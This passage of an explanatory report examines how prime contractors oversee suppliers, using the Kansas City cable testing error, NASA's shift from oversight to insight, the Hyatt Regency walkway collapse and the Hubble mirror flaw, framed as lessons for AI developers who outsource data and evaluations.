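# Oversight of subcontractors and outside vendors: engineering failures and their lessons for AI developers

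## How prime contractors supervise the firms below them

Chains of firms build aircraft, reactors and spacecraft. The prime contractor, at the top of the chain, holds the contract with the customer and is responsible for the whole product, including parts that other firms make. It hires subcontractors to do much of the work, and they hire subcontractors of their own. Supervising the chain means finding out, often at second hand, whether other firms have met the customer's requirements. AI developers now face a similar task because they buy labelled data, test sets and some of their safety evaluations from outside firms.

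A small case from the US nuclear weapons programme shows how a prime contractor can miss a mistake made two levels below it. The Kansas City National Security Campus, a government plant that Honeywell runs, buys flexible electrical cables from Printed Circuits. The drawing for each cable sets a maximum resistance for every contact pad, and Printed Circuits hired another firm, Gardien, to test the cables against it. Gardien's test program still used out-of-date limits that were looser than those for production cables. Twenty cables that should have failed therefore passed, and the plant accepted them. The error came to light because someone made an allegation to the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General in September 2019. The office reviewed all of Gardien's test data for the two part numbers involved and confirmed the error in *Allegation on Weapons Quality Assurance at the Kansas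 City National Security Campus* (2021). The plant then scrapped cables or cleared them for use through a formal exception process, and the inspectors expected no effect on the weapons.

### From specification to acceptance

A part like this cable goes through six steps, and at each one a firm sends the next firm a document containing the requirement or evidence that it has been met.

| Step | Who decides | Who checks | What passes on |
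|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The customer, or the designer it appoints | Reviewers on the customer's side | Drawings and a specification |
| Flow-down | The prime contractor's buyer | The prime contractor's engineers | A purchase order that repeats the requirements |
| Detailed design | The prime contractor or the supplier, depending on the contract | A design review | Production drawings |
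| Fabrication | The supplier | The supplier's inspectors, sometimes with the buyer's | The part and its build record |
| Inspection | The supplier, or a test firm it hires | The supplier's quality staff | A test report, often with a certificate |
| Acceptance | The prime contractor, then the customer | Whoever receives the part | An acceptance record, or a written exception |

Flow-down means copying the customer's requirements into the contracts of every firm further down, and the problem with the cable arose at this step. The resistance limits had to pass from the drawing to Printed Circuits, then to Gardien, and then into Gardien's test program. Kansas City's own review blamed Gardien for not updating the program. The DOE Office of Inspector General also wrote that Gardien tested against the requirements it had received, so it is not entirely clear whether Gardien overlooked the new limits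 or nobody sent them. Hastings and Gardner (2011), in *Supplier Risk Evaluation and Control*, a guide for US space programmes, advise the prime contractor to confirm the requirements again after it awards the subcontract and before any work starts. They argue that a design review is too late to discover that the supplier has misread the requirements.

The type of contract determines who is responsible for the detailed design. Under a "build-to-print" contract, the prime contractor is responsible for the engineering and the supplier makes the part from the drawing. Under a "build-to-specification" contract, the supplier gets a list of what the product must do and does the engineering itself. The Kansas City cables were close to build-to-print, with drawings from Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons programme's design agency. Even under build-to-print, the supplier makes choices about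 materials and process that can change the part.

A buyer can still accept a part that misses its specification if it decides the part is good enough. In the weapons programme, the document for this is a Specification Exception Release. The inspector general's office examined the practice in 2014 and found that sites sometimes accepted nonconforming parts on an expert's undocumented opinion.

### What each tool of supervision can find

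Buyers approve suppliers before placing orders. The buyer judges whether a firm has the equipment, staff and quality system for the job, or relies on an outside body to judge it. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, runs a licensing scheme of this sort. Its standards director, David Miller, said in the National Academies' *Panel 4*, part of the record of a workshop on bolts for oil and gas equipment, that API had issued more than 4,500 licences in 71 countries and that holders had to pass regular independent audits. Approval excludes firms that could not do the work at all, but it rests on a firm's record, so the buyer learns little from it about later batches. Jacobson (2014), in *IG Clears Kansas City QA Program Despite Recent Parts Problem*, reported that one vendor had supplied nonconforming parts to the same Kansas City plant for nearly 30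 years.

In an audit, outsiders examine whether a firm follows the specifications, standards and contracts that bind it. An older edition of NASA's software engineering handbook distinguishes audits, which check compliance, from technical reviews, which assess the technical quality of the work. An auditor at Gardien could have confirmed that a procedure for updating test programs existed, but would have needed a lucky sample to find that this particular program had not been updated to match the drawing. The results of API's own audits between 2013 and 2016 are consistent with this focus on compliance. Under its bolt specification, according to Miller, the most common failing was in keeping records (a new requirement at the time), followed by qualifying sources of raw material. Only 31 manufacturers were working to that specification, so the ranking is rough.

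Inspecting at the supplier's plant lets the buyer's own staff see a part before later assembly hides it. NASA has long had the power to post quality and engineering staff in its contractors' plants. The Journal of Space Commerce argues that these resident staff do more than auditors who arrive after the fact, because their presence changes what the contractor reports internally. That seems plausible, but the trade journal gives no measurements to support it.

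An inspector's findings also depend on the method. Andy Woodfield of GE Aviation told the National Academies workshop about the ultrasonic inspection of titanium for jet engines in the 1970s and 1980s. This method was the state of the art, but it probably missed flaws of the size that broke an engine disc on a DC-10 near Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. More than 100 people died in the crash.

A hold point is a step beyond which work may not continue until a named person has inspected it and signed. Its strength is that the work stops if the inspector does not come. Choosing the right step is difficult. Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, studied eight accidents and near-accidents, including the Soviet Soyuz 1 flight of 1967. Workers had baked the spacecraft's heat protection, and the baking damaged the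 parachute container. Both parachutes failed and the cosmonaut died. An inspector who checked the container before the baking would have found it sound. Inadequate requirements for inspection or for a second check were among the nine most frequent causes across the eight cases, and this category includes requirements based on a wrong assumption.

A certificate of conformance is the supplier's signed statement that a delivered item meets the specification. It costs little, but issuing one does not reveal defects. Buyers want it because it shows who is responsible for the claim, but as evidence it is only as good as the test behind it. A certificate for the 20 cables would have been false, though whoever signed it would probably have believed it.

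In an acceptance test, someone measures the item before the buyer takes it. This catches departures from the test program's limits under the test conditions. Hastings and Gardner list defects that get past, including parts that survive a weak screening test but fail in life testing, and workmanship defects that the supplier's inspectors missed and that show up only when the prime contractor assembles the unit. They want tests of the part, the unit and the whole system, so that a later test might catch what an earlier one missed. At Kansas City, staff might well have found the problem by remeasuring a few of the cables against the current drawing, if their sample had included a bad one.

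Most of these tools take the design and the requirement as given. In an independent review, people who did not do the work and do not depend on its author's assumptions check the design itself for errors. A review can easily be independent in name only, and it adds little if the reviewers share the designers' error. Before the first space shuttle launch in 1981, engineers expected a pressure wave from the booster rockets at ignition, but they validated their model with data from a Tomahawk missile motor, which ignites at a much lower pressure. The model underestimated the wave, which came close to destroying the orbiter, as Barth and colleagues recount. A second team using the same motor data would have made a similarly low estimate.

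### Oversight and insight

How far the customer uses these tools itself is a choice, and NASA has two words for the options. Under oversight, the customer takes an active part in the contractor's decisions and approves the work before it goes on. Under insight, the customer watches and the contractor decides. NASA's handbook describes insight as a range, from reading quarterly reports at the low end to witnessing tests at the high end. For software it sets a minimum of five activities:

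- monitoring how the supplier integrates the product
- reviewing whether the supplier's verification (its checks against the specification) is adequate
- reviewing source data and the studies in which the supplier compared design options
- auditing the development process
- attending reviews and technical meetings

The contract has to spell these out, because a customer that wants to watch needs a right of access.

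Watching a contractor's work takes fewer people than approving it, which makes insight attractive when money is short. NASA's shuttle programme moved towards insight in the 1990s. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, told the agency that the shuttle was mature enough to need considerably less NASA oversight. The next year NASA signed a contract that put a single company, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, in charge of much of the shuttle's operation. Between 1993 and 2002 the programme's contractor workforce fell from 26,310 to 15,744, about 40%, while NASA's own shuttle staff fell from 3,781 to 1,718, about 55%. The number of contractor employees for every NASA employee therefore rose from roughly seven to nine. Not all of the NASA staff were supervisors, but it is fairly clear that NASA had fewer people to supervise its contractors.

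Some insiders objected at the time. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995 that NASA had always used two engineering teams there, one from the contractor and one from the government, to check each other's work. He conceded that this was expensive but thought it was the main reason for the shuttle's success. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the investigators reached a similar view. According to Warwick's report for FlightGlobal, John Logsdon, a member of the investigation board, said NASA had wrongly believed the shuttle was mature, and that it had been a mistake to hand operations to a contractor and back off its safety oversight as a result.

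NASA took the lighter approach again for its next crewed vehicles. In 2014 it awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts under which the companies own their spacecraft and NASA buys rides. On the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner, in June 2024, thrusters failed as the craft approached the International Space Station, and the crew temporarily lost full control. They docked safely, but Starliner later returned to Earth without them. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the root causes that NASA's investigators identified: NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited its insight into the development, and Boeing had relied on subcontractors without sufficient oversight, which left gaps in the qualification of hardware. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also said the agency had applied "insight versus oversight"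 inconsistently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

Light oversight cannot be the whole explanation, because SpaceX worked under the same kind of contract. It obtained certification in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by the time the NASA Office of Inspector General published its 2026 review, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. A customer that supervises lightly depends more on how good the contractor is and is less likely to find out in time that it chose badly.

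### Who answers in law

In regulated fields, the prime contractor has a legal duty to control its suppliers. The Kansas City plant, for example, works under a Department of Energy (DOE) quality assurance order. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the order requires contractors to procure items and services that meet established requirements and perform as specified.

In civil nuclear power, under Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50), a company that applies for or holds a plant licence may delegate the work of its quality programme to contractors, but it keeps responsibility for the programme. Whether it buys an item directly or through subcontractors, the company must, as appropriate to the item, evaluate the source, obtain objective evidence of quality from the supplier, inspect at the supplier's works and examine the goods on delivery.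 Documents showing that the item conforms must be at the plant before anyone installs or uses it. The company must also reassess its suppliers' quality control at intervals that reflect the product's importance and complexity. It must run planned, periodic audits, using trained auditors who have no direct responsibility for the area under audit.

The aviation rule, 14 CFR 21.137, is shorter and does not prescribe a method. It applies to holders of a production certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's permission to manufacture an approved design. The holder needs written procedures to ensure that every product, part or service from a supplier conforms to the holder's requirements. It also needs a process for suppliers to report items they released and later found not to conform. This second requirement implies that some defects will pass every check and reach the customer (the industry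 calls these quality escapes).

In both fields, a firm that contracts out work remains responsible for it. NASA, the customer for Starliner, took the same position. Isaacman said in NASA's statement that Boeing had built the spacecraft, but that NASA had accepted it and launched two astronauts in it.

### The information gap

A buyer can have a duty to supervise a supplier without knowing enough to do it. The buyer sees the supplier's work only through documents and occasional visits. Hastings and Gardner point to the many daily business decisions at a supplier that can affect the product. The buyer presumably knows least under build-to-specification contracts, where its engineers did not do the design and may not know what to ask. Buyers who lack this knowledge tend to rely on the supplier's reputation instead. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA was overconfident in Boeing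 at first because the company had long experience and was using components that had already flown. NASA also had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data but did not use it, and so did not fully analyse the simulation failures.

Closing the gap costs money. Hastings and Gardner list the staff a prime contractor needs to oversee its suppliers: quality representatives, inspectors at the source, field and specialist engineers, buyers, and financial auditors. In the model they use, the cost rises in proportion to the number of suppliers. Honeywell's subcontract records at Kansas City totaled about $2.72 billion over fiscal years 2015 to 2019, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Subcontract Administration at the Kansas City National Security Campus* (2021), and 20 cables are a very small part of that. A buyer has to choose which suppliers to supervise closely,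 and it can reasonably do little about standard parts that have an established outside inspection regime. Suppliers that pass work on to other firms are a harder case. Hastings and Gardner warn that some suppliers are too small to have a quality system that covers the firms below them, and they want the prime contractor to also assess whether a supplier can oversee those firms.

Finally, each firm may assume another has checked. The DOE Office of Inspector General found an example in a second type of cable at Kansas City. Sandia's drawing called for a laminate with copper on one side, which is not readily available, so Printed Circuits made its own from copper foil and resin-impregnated sheet. Kansas City did not tell Sandia about the change at the time. The foil appeared in the qualification document, but Sandia's staff missed it when they later reviewed and approved the document. Kansas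 City took the approval as proof that the cable met the design. Sandia's officials said afterwards that they would have refused the change if anyone had told them at the time, and the part's designer worried that a rougher surface could trap contaminants. By then Printed Circuits had made several lots. When Sandia analysed the foil cables, it found them at least as clean as the kind it had specified, and accepted them.

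## The Hyatt Regency walkways: a design change that no firm calculated

At the Kansas City plant, the designer's staff approved a document without noticing the supplier's change in it. In 1979, structural engineers in the same city approved a change to the suspended walkways of the Hyatt Regency Hotel without calculating its effect, and the results were far worse. On the evening of 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, two of the walkways fell into the lobby, where between 1,500 and 2,000 people had gathered for a dance. The collapse killed 114 people.

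The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) documents the physical cause well. The Bureau, a federal measurement laboratory, examined the wreckage and tested copies of the failed parts, but did not try to settle who was to blame. That question came up when Missouri's licensing board brought a case against the structural engineers. Judge Smith (1988) set out who had done what in the appeal court's decision, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*.

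### The firms

The owner, Crown Center Redevelopment Corporation, had one group of firms for the design and another for the construction.

- PBNDML was the architect, and it chose the structural engineer.
- Gillum-Colaco, a Texas company, contracted with the architect to do the structural engineering and passed all of it to G.C.E. International by subcontract. G.C.E.'s president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the structural drawings. He was therefore the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who is legally responsible for a structure's design. His employee Daniel Duncan ran the project.
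- Eldridge & Son was the general contractor.
- Havens Steel Company fabricated and erected the steel as a subcontractor.
- WRW did the detailing for Havens, according to a course handout from PDHonline. Detailing means preparing the shop drawings, which tell the fabricator's workers exactly how to cut, drill and join each piece. One of WRW's principals was a registered engineer.

The owner also hired an inspection firm, General Testing, and Concordia Project Management managed the construction. Smith's opinion treats the shop drawings as Havens's own work and does not mention WRW.

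### The load on one nut

Three walkways crossed the lobby. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Each walkway rested on three steel box beams. The fabricator made each beam by welding two C-shaped channels together along their edges. At each end of the beam, a rod passed through holes in the box, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up.

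In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. If one walkway puts a load P on each rod, the rod carries 2P above the fourth floor, because both walkways hang from it. But the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only the fourth-floor walkway, so it carries P.

Havens built it with two rods instead. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other started at the fourth-floor beam, four inches further in, and ran down to the second-floor beam. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried the load from both walkways, 2P. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one moves his grip to the upper one's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

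By the Bureau's figures, a typical span of the fourth-floor walkway had a design weight of 16,500 pounds, and a crowd at the specified 100 pounds per square foot added 24,100, for a total of 40,600. Each beam carried half the load of the span on either side, equal to one full span, and split it between two rods, so P was about 20,300 pounds. The Bureau's figure for 2P is 40,700.

A connection must also be able to hold more than its design load. The steel specification behind the Kansas City building code implied a safety factor of at least 1.67, so the original connection should not have failed below 1.67 times its design load of 20,300 pounds, or about 33,900 pounds. To find the actual strength, the Bureau's engineers loaded copies of the box beams until they failed and tested a beam from the hotel.

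| Connection between box beam and rod (pounds) | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the fourth-floor nut | P | 2P |
| Design load under the code | 20,300 | 40,700 |
| Lowest failure load the code would lead one to expect | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Failure load estimated from the tests | 20,500 | 18,600 (average of six) |
| Highest estimated load on the day | 11,500 (at the second floor) | 21,400 |

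The original connection thus had about 60% of the strength it should have had, and the connection as built had about 27%. Smith's opinion gives the second figure as 31%, but it seems to misread the Bureau's report, where 31% is the load on the day of the collapse as a share of the expected strength.

The crowd contributed little of that load. At the most heavily loaded connection, the walkways' own weight accounted for 18,900 pounds and the people on them for at most 2,500. The Bureau estimated from a television crew's videotape that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. At the average weight it assumed, they weighed about 5% of the crowd load that the code required the walkways to hold. The six connections could barely support the empty walkways, and once one failed, the others could not carry its share of the load. The Bureau found that dancing, poor materials and poor workmanship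 played no significant part in the collapse.

With continuous rods, the walkways would have stayed up that evening, since the connections could hold 20,500 pounds and the heaviest load on any of them would have been 11,500. The third-floor walkway, which kept the one-rod arrangement, did stay up. But it had only about 53% of the expected strength because it was wider and its loads were higher, and Smith noted that it had a "high probability" of failing during the building's life. The change of rods therefore explains why the walkways fell when they did, but they would have violated the building code even without the change.

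*Hyatt‐Regency Walkway Collapse*, a paper in the *Journal of Structural Engineering*, analysed ways to strengthen the connection, such as a heavy washer plate, and tested simple replicas. Its results generally agreed with the Bureau's. *Kansas City, MO*, by the engineering firm SGH, also blames a grossly flawed connection and describes the walkways as close to collapse from the start. The construction manager's insurer hired SGH, so the firm was not neutral, but the Bureau had no such client and reached the same conclusion about the connection.

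### From the first sketch to the stamped drawings

Duncan's preliminary sketches included loads and other information about the connection, but the final structural drawing, sheet S405.1 of May 1978, left some of this out. It also specified ordinary steel for the rods where the design needed high-strength steel, and did not call for a special weld or for the stiffeners and bearing plates that would have spread the load. Gillum sealed the drawings. The state commission that heard the licensing case found that he had neither reviewed this sheet nor made sure anyone else had.

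Kansas City's codes office then approved the plans, including a connection that did not meet the city's code. The review notes the Bureau obtained deal with fire. They led to an agreement to encase the steel in gypsum board, which made up about 13% of the weight of a typical span. The Bureau could not tell whether anyone had changed the structural details to allow for that weight.

Havens proposed the two-rod arrangement because of what Smith calls "certain fabricating problems". The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* dates the change to January and February 1979 and describes the communications between Havens and G.C.E. as disputed. No one disputes that Duncan approved the change. He agreed that the shear in the beam's side walls had to be calculated before approval and testified that he had done so, but the commission found no such calculation in G.C.E.'s records. The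 Bureau had also tried unsuccessfully, through the mayor's office, to get the original design calculations and any change orders for the walkways.

One of the architects asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan told him it was. The engineers argued on appeal that this conversation was about the walkways' appearance. Smith rejected this, partly because it is hard to see why an architect would ask a structural engineer about that.

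The shop drawings, dated between 7 January and 9 February 1979, showed the two rods. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped them as reviewed. At G.C.E., a technician had compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings. He noticed the change from one rod to two and asked Duncan about it and about the rods' strength. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". This was true of the load in the rods, which may be why the answer satisfied both of them. Duncan did not sketch the assembled connection or picture how its parts fitted together, as engineers normally do in such a review. If he had, he would probably have seen that the lower walkway hung from the upper one.

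These stamps are different from Gillum's seal, which went on the structural drawings before the shop drawings existed. A review stamp allows the fabricator to go ahead. G.C.E.'s stamp should also have assured the owner that an engineer had checked the connection. G.C.E.'s contract required it to review shop drawings against the design concept, and its own procedures called for a detailed check of every unusual connection. But its stamp was based on the technician's comparison of sizes and materials. That was only verification, and even a perfect comparison with the design drawings could not have shown that the design was too weak. The other two stamps probably added little, because the architect already had Duncan's assurance about the connection, and neither the Bureau nor Smith describes any calculation by the contractor.

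### The roof collapse and the check that was not made

The atrium roof collapsed during construction, which gave the engineers another chance to find the error. Investigators blamed poor workmanship, but G.C.E.'s own inquiry found errors in its design drawings for the atrium and discrepancies it had missed in the shop drawings, none of which involved the walkways.

The owner and the architect then directed G.C.E., for an extra fee, to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised the owner's representative that he would personally look at every connection in the hotel. The construction manager specifically asked for an inspection of the walkway steel, including the connections, and Duncan later told him it had been done. G.C.E. wrote of the walkways in its report, "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory," but the engineers had checked only the roof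 steel.

After a failure, the customer rightly asked for a wider review, paid for it and named the part that was in fact defective. But it asked the designers to check their own work and relied on their account of what they found. An outside peer reviewer, such as those sometimes used for bridge designs, would have had less reason to assume that the walkways were sound.

Routine inspections did not catch the defect either. In August 1979 General Testing inspected bolted connections but noted that the walkways were inaccessible because of metal decking or "difficulty of position". A torque wrench would in any case have shown only whether the bolts were tight, and the defect was in the design. The architect's daily log for 30 October 1979 records a report that fitters were refusing to work on one of the walkways, apparently the fourth-floor one, because of a comment by a team inspecting the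 atrium connections. The Bureau quoted the entry but did not explain what the comment was or whether anyone followed it up.

### Who had to design the connection

Duncan and Gillum argued in their defence that designing the connection was Havens's job. This argument had some basis. Structural engineers commonly left steel connections to the fabricator, Havens employed engineers who could design them, and according to PDHonline it advertised engineering services to its customers. Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design this connection.

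The commission based its answer partly on the type of connection. A fabricator's staff can design a simple connection by looking it up in the steel industry's manual, even if they are not engineers. An engineer is needed for a complex one, which has unusual loads or loads from several directions. The walkway connections were between these two types. The commission called them special because the rods put concentrated loads on the beams in a way the manual did not fully cover, and because the whole walkway would fall if one connection failed.

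The case also depended on what Duncan had drawn. By custom, an engineer who wants the fabricator to design a connection indicates this in his drawings and supplies the loads. Duncan's drawings looked like a finished design and left out loads that Havens would have needed. Havens assumed the connection was already designed and prepared its shop drawings on that basis. According to the commission's findings, each firm thought the other had done the engineering, though Havens had better reason to think so. Because Havens was not a party to the licensing case, the case did not have to resolve why the fabricator's engineers did not question a change that their own firm had proposed.

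When the engineers appealed, Smith held that the custom did not matter. Under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any plan for a project is responsible for all of the project's engineering, unless he attaches a signed and sealed statement that identifies the documents he takes responsibility for and disclaims the rest. Gillum had attached no such statement. A custom that conflicts with a statute has no legal force, and the legislature could change the law if it wanted to let engineers rely on fabricators in this way. The engineer could therefore let someone else do the design work, but he would still be responsible for the result.

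Gillum's best argument was that he could not accept responsibility for the people who prepared the shop drawings, because he testified that they did not work under his direction and he had no authority over them. This complaint seems reasonable in general but weaker here. Although G.C.E. could not give orders to Havens's staff, it had a contractual duty to review their drawings, and nothing could go ahead as drawn without its approval. Smith also pointed out that the statute exempted fabricators' employees from licensing. If responsibility could move to them, there might be no licensed engineer responsible for the connection.

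The commission had found both men grossly negligent, defining gross negligence as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court accepted this definition and judged the engineers' conduct as a whole. It held that the board did not need to show that any particular error had caused the collapse, since the engineers had broken their duty once the defective design went into the building with their approval. Smith remarked that the flaws in the original drawings might not have been critical if someone had properly reviewed the shop drawings.

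The court upheld the revocation of Duncan's and Gillum's licences and of G.C.E.'s certificate to practise. It reversed one finding, that Gillum had committed misconduct by failing to carry out the atrium review and falsely representing that his company had done it. The evidence fully supported the finding, but the board had not included that charge in its complaint.

The decision concerns professional discipline, which Missouri law treats as protecting the public, and it does not settle who owes compensation. People suing designers have since cited it to argue that a seal creates a duty by itself, according to vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*. The rule depends on the wording of Missouri's statute, so it does not hold in the same form everywhere. However, Smith cited cases from five other states to show that Missouri was not alone in attaching legal responsibility to an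 engineer's seal.

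## The Hubble mirror and Mars Climate Orbiter: contractor errors that other measurements had shown

Nobody calculated the strength of the Hyatt's walkway connection, so the engineers had no figure that contradicted their approval. In two NASA projects, there were measurements that pointed to an error. In 1981, two optical tests at the contractor Perkin-Elmer gave signs that the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope was the wrong shape. In 1999, the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite on its way to Mars, could see for months that their thruster data did not fit the spacecraft's motion. A contractor made the original mistake in both cases, but NASA staff also had chances to catch it.

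### How Perkin-Elmer tested the mirror

The space shuttle carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990, and two months later NASA announced that the telescope could not focus properly. A board led by Lew Allen, the director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), investigated. Its report, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), traced the blur to the primary mirror, a glass disc 2.4 metres across. Perkin-Elmer, the prime contractor for the optics, had made the mirror. Lockheed, the other prime contractor, joined the optics to the rest of the spacecraft.

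Opticians shape a mirror by reflecting light from its surface to find where the shape is wrong, polishing away a little glass in those places, and testing again. An error in the test therefore leads them to polish the mirror to the wrong shape.

A spherical mirror is easy to test because light from the centre of the sphere hits the whole surface head-on and comes straight back. But it gives blurred images because rays that hit the edge focus nearer the mirror than rays that hit the middle, a defect called spherical aberration. To avoid this, Hubble's mirror had to be a hyperboloid, which is slightly flatter towards the edge than a sphere. A hyperboloid is harder to test because light from a single point does not all come straight back.

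A null corrector, a small set of lenses or mirrors, solves this problem by reshaping the test beam so that it would strike a perfect hyperboloid head-on at every point. A technician combines the returning light with a reference beam and photographs the resulting pattern of bright and dark bands. If the bands are straight and evenly spaced, the mirror matches the beam, but if they bend, the mirror needs more polishing.

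Makers of earlier telescopes had used refractive null correctors, which consist only of lenses. Perkin-Elmer decided these were not precise enough for Hubble and designed a reflective null corrector with two small mirrors and one lens. Engineers could calculate the shape of its beam from the dimensions of the three parts and the distances between them. Those distances had to be correct to within 10 micrometres (0.01 millimetres), and the design was supposed to let engineers remeasure them at any time.

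Perkin-Elmer planned to use this one instrument both to guide the polishing and to approve the finished mirror, and NASA agreed. A fault in the corrector would therefore spoil the mirror and then make the spoiled mirror look perfect.

### A lens 1.3 millimetres out of place

In 1990 the board found the corrector still at the top of its test tower, unused since 1982. Its lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, 130 times the permitted error. The board had no record of how this had happened, but it re-enacted the most likely explanation in the laboratory.

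Perkin-Elmer's technicians had set the distance with a metal rod of known length. They located the end of the rod by bouncing a narrow beam of light off it. To keep the beam centred, they had fitted the end with a cap that had a small hole in the middle and a non-reflective coating. Some of the coating had broken away beside the hole, and the beam seems to have bounced off this bare patch instead of the rod. That made the reading wrong by the thickness of the cap's top plus the gap beneath it. When the board's staff tried the procedure with the original equipment, they found the mistake easy to make.

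The technicians could not move the lens as far as the measurement required because its adjusting screws had reached their limit, so they added spacers. Unplanned spacers normally require a formal nonconformance review. A NASA representative remembered approving one, but the board found no paperwork. Nobody repeated the measurement either. The longer rod that Perkin-Elmer had made for Hubble was a single piece and did not fit into the corrector once it was assembled. A new rod made in two pieces would have fitted.

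The polishers matched the mirror to the corrector's beam very precisely, to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the red laser light used in testing. But the beam was wrong by about 0.4 of a wavelength, or about 250 nanometres, which was ten times what the specification allowed. The telescope should have gathered 70% of a star's light into a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In orbit, that much light filled a circle seven times as wide.

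### The two tests that disagreed

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that could show the error, but it had built neither as an independent check on the finished mirror.

| Instrument | What Perkin-Elmer used it for | What it showed in 1981 | Accuracy, as the board found in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | Final polishing and approval | An almost perfect mirror | Wrong by about 0.4 wavelengths |
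| Inverse null corrector | Aligning the reflective corrector | Spherical aberration in the reflective corrector | Better than 0.14 wavelengths |
| Refractive null corrector | Early polishing and measuring the mirror's radius | Spherical aberration in the mirror | Better than 0.02 wavelengths |

The inverse null corrector simulated a perfect primary mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective corrector at the start and end of each test session, which should have produced straight interference bands. The bands were curved every time, and no adjustment straightened them.

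The refractive corrector was the older type, which used only lenses. In May 1981 Perkin-Elmer used it to measure the curve at the centre of the mirror, which the reflective corrector could not do because its mirrors had holes in the middle. Away from the centre, the bands were visibly bent. However, the procedure covered only the bands near the centre, and nobody analysed the others until 1990.

These results were harder to dismiss together than separately because they came from different tests. The inverse corrector tested the reflective corrector without using the real mirror, while the refractive corrector replaced the reflective corrector in a test of the mirror itself. Perkin-Elmer could keep trusting the reflective corrector only by believing that both of the other instruments were faulty.

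It did believe this. Its engineers called the reflective corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified", although they never defined the terms and the board found no document that certified anything. They blamed the curved bands from the inverse corrector on errors in the spacing of its lenses. The board did find a small design error in that instrument, but it was much too small to explain the bands.

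The engineers' more serious mistake was failing to recognize that a less precise instrument can still detect a large error. They believed that only the reflective corrector could measure the mirror to 0.01 of a wavelength, and they were probably right that neither of the others could verify it to that standard. But the error was 0.4 of a wavelength, about three times the uncertainty of the inverse corrector and 20 times that of the refractive one.

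Some staff in the division that made the mirror were deeply worried by the conflicting data. According to testimony to the board, they took their concerns to the head of measurement and the division manager, and the matter went no further. Perkin-Elmer's best optical scientists, including the designers of the test equipment, worked in other parts of the company and did not see the results. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that, according to Allen, senior staff had attributed the data to a faulty piece of test equipment. A spokesman for the company, which by then belonged to Hughes, said only that its officials were studying the board's report.

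Because the mirror was so difficult to make, NASA had also told Perkin-Elmer to hire Eastman Kodak to make a spare. Kodak used two null correctors that both differed from Perkin-Elmer's, and the board had every reason to think that Kodak's mirror was the right shape. Testing either company's mirror with the other's equipment would have exposed the error. Nobody did this, and the two firms, which were strong competitors, exchanged little technical information.

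Testing the complete telescope at full precision would have cost about as much as the optics themselves. Managers assumed a cruder test would be worthless, for much the same reason that the engineers had ignored the less precise correctors. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for a gross error, but the managers did not take the idea seriously.

### Where the quality staff were

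Neither Perkin-Elmer's quality staff nor NASA's watched the assembly of the reflective corrector. It was assembled behind a cipher-locked door that only the measurement engineers could open, and the quality staff did not know the instrument existed until it was moved to the test tower. NASA's board found that Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers had decided to keep quality staff out of key areas at critical times, and that the project office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had agreed. The Defense Department's contract inspectors joined the project only after the mirror was finished.

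Secret military work at the same site at first limited how many NASA staff could enter, but NASA negotiated unlimited access, and the board did not accept the early limit as an excuse. A bigger problem was probably that Perkin-Elmer's quality staff answered to the manager of the telescope project, who was under pressure over cost and schedule. The board found no written protest from the quality staff about being shut out.

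Perkin-Elmer also classed the corrector as standard test equipment, so it was exempt from the records and reviews that flight hardware needed. This made little sense, because the mirror's shape depended entirely on the corrector.

The board thought the error would probably never have occurred if Perkin-Elmer had followed its quality plan rigorously. That may be a little optimistic, because the quality staff were not optical experts and the test procedures often did not say what a correct result looked like. An inspector could have looked at curved bands without seeing a problem. But inspectors did not need to understand optics to ask why the lens had spacers under it, or to notice that nobody had followed the procedure's requirement to secure the lens's adjustment mechanism against movement.

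### Pound-seconds and newton-seconds

The Mars Climate Orbiter mistake was in a file that one organisation passed to another. JPL managed the mission for NASA and navigated the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the prime contractor, built it and operated it from Denver after its launch in December 1998. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

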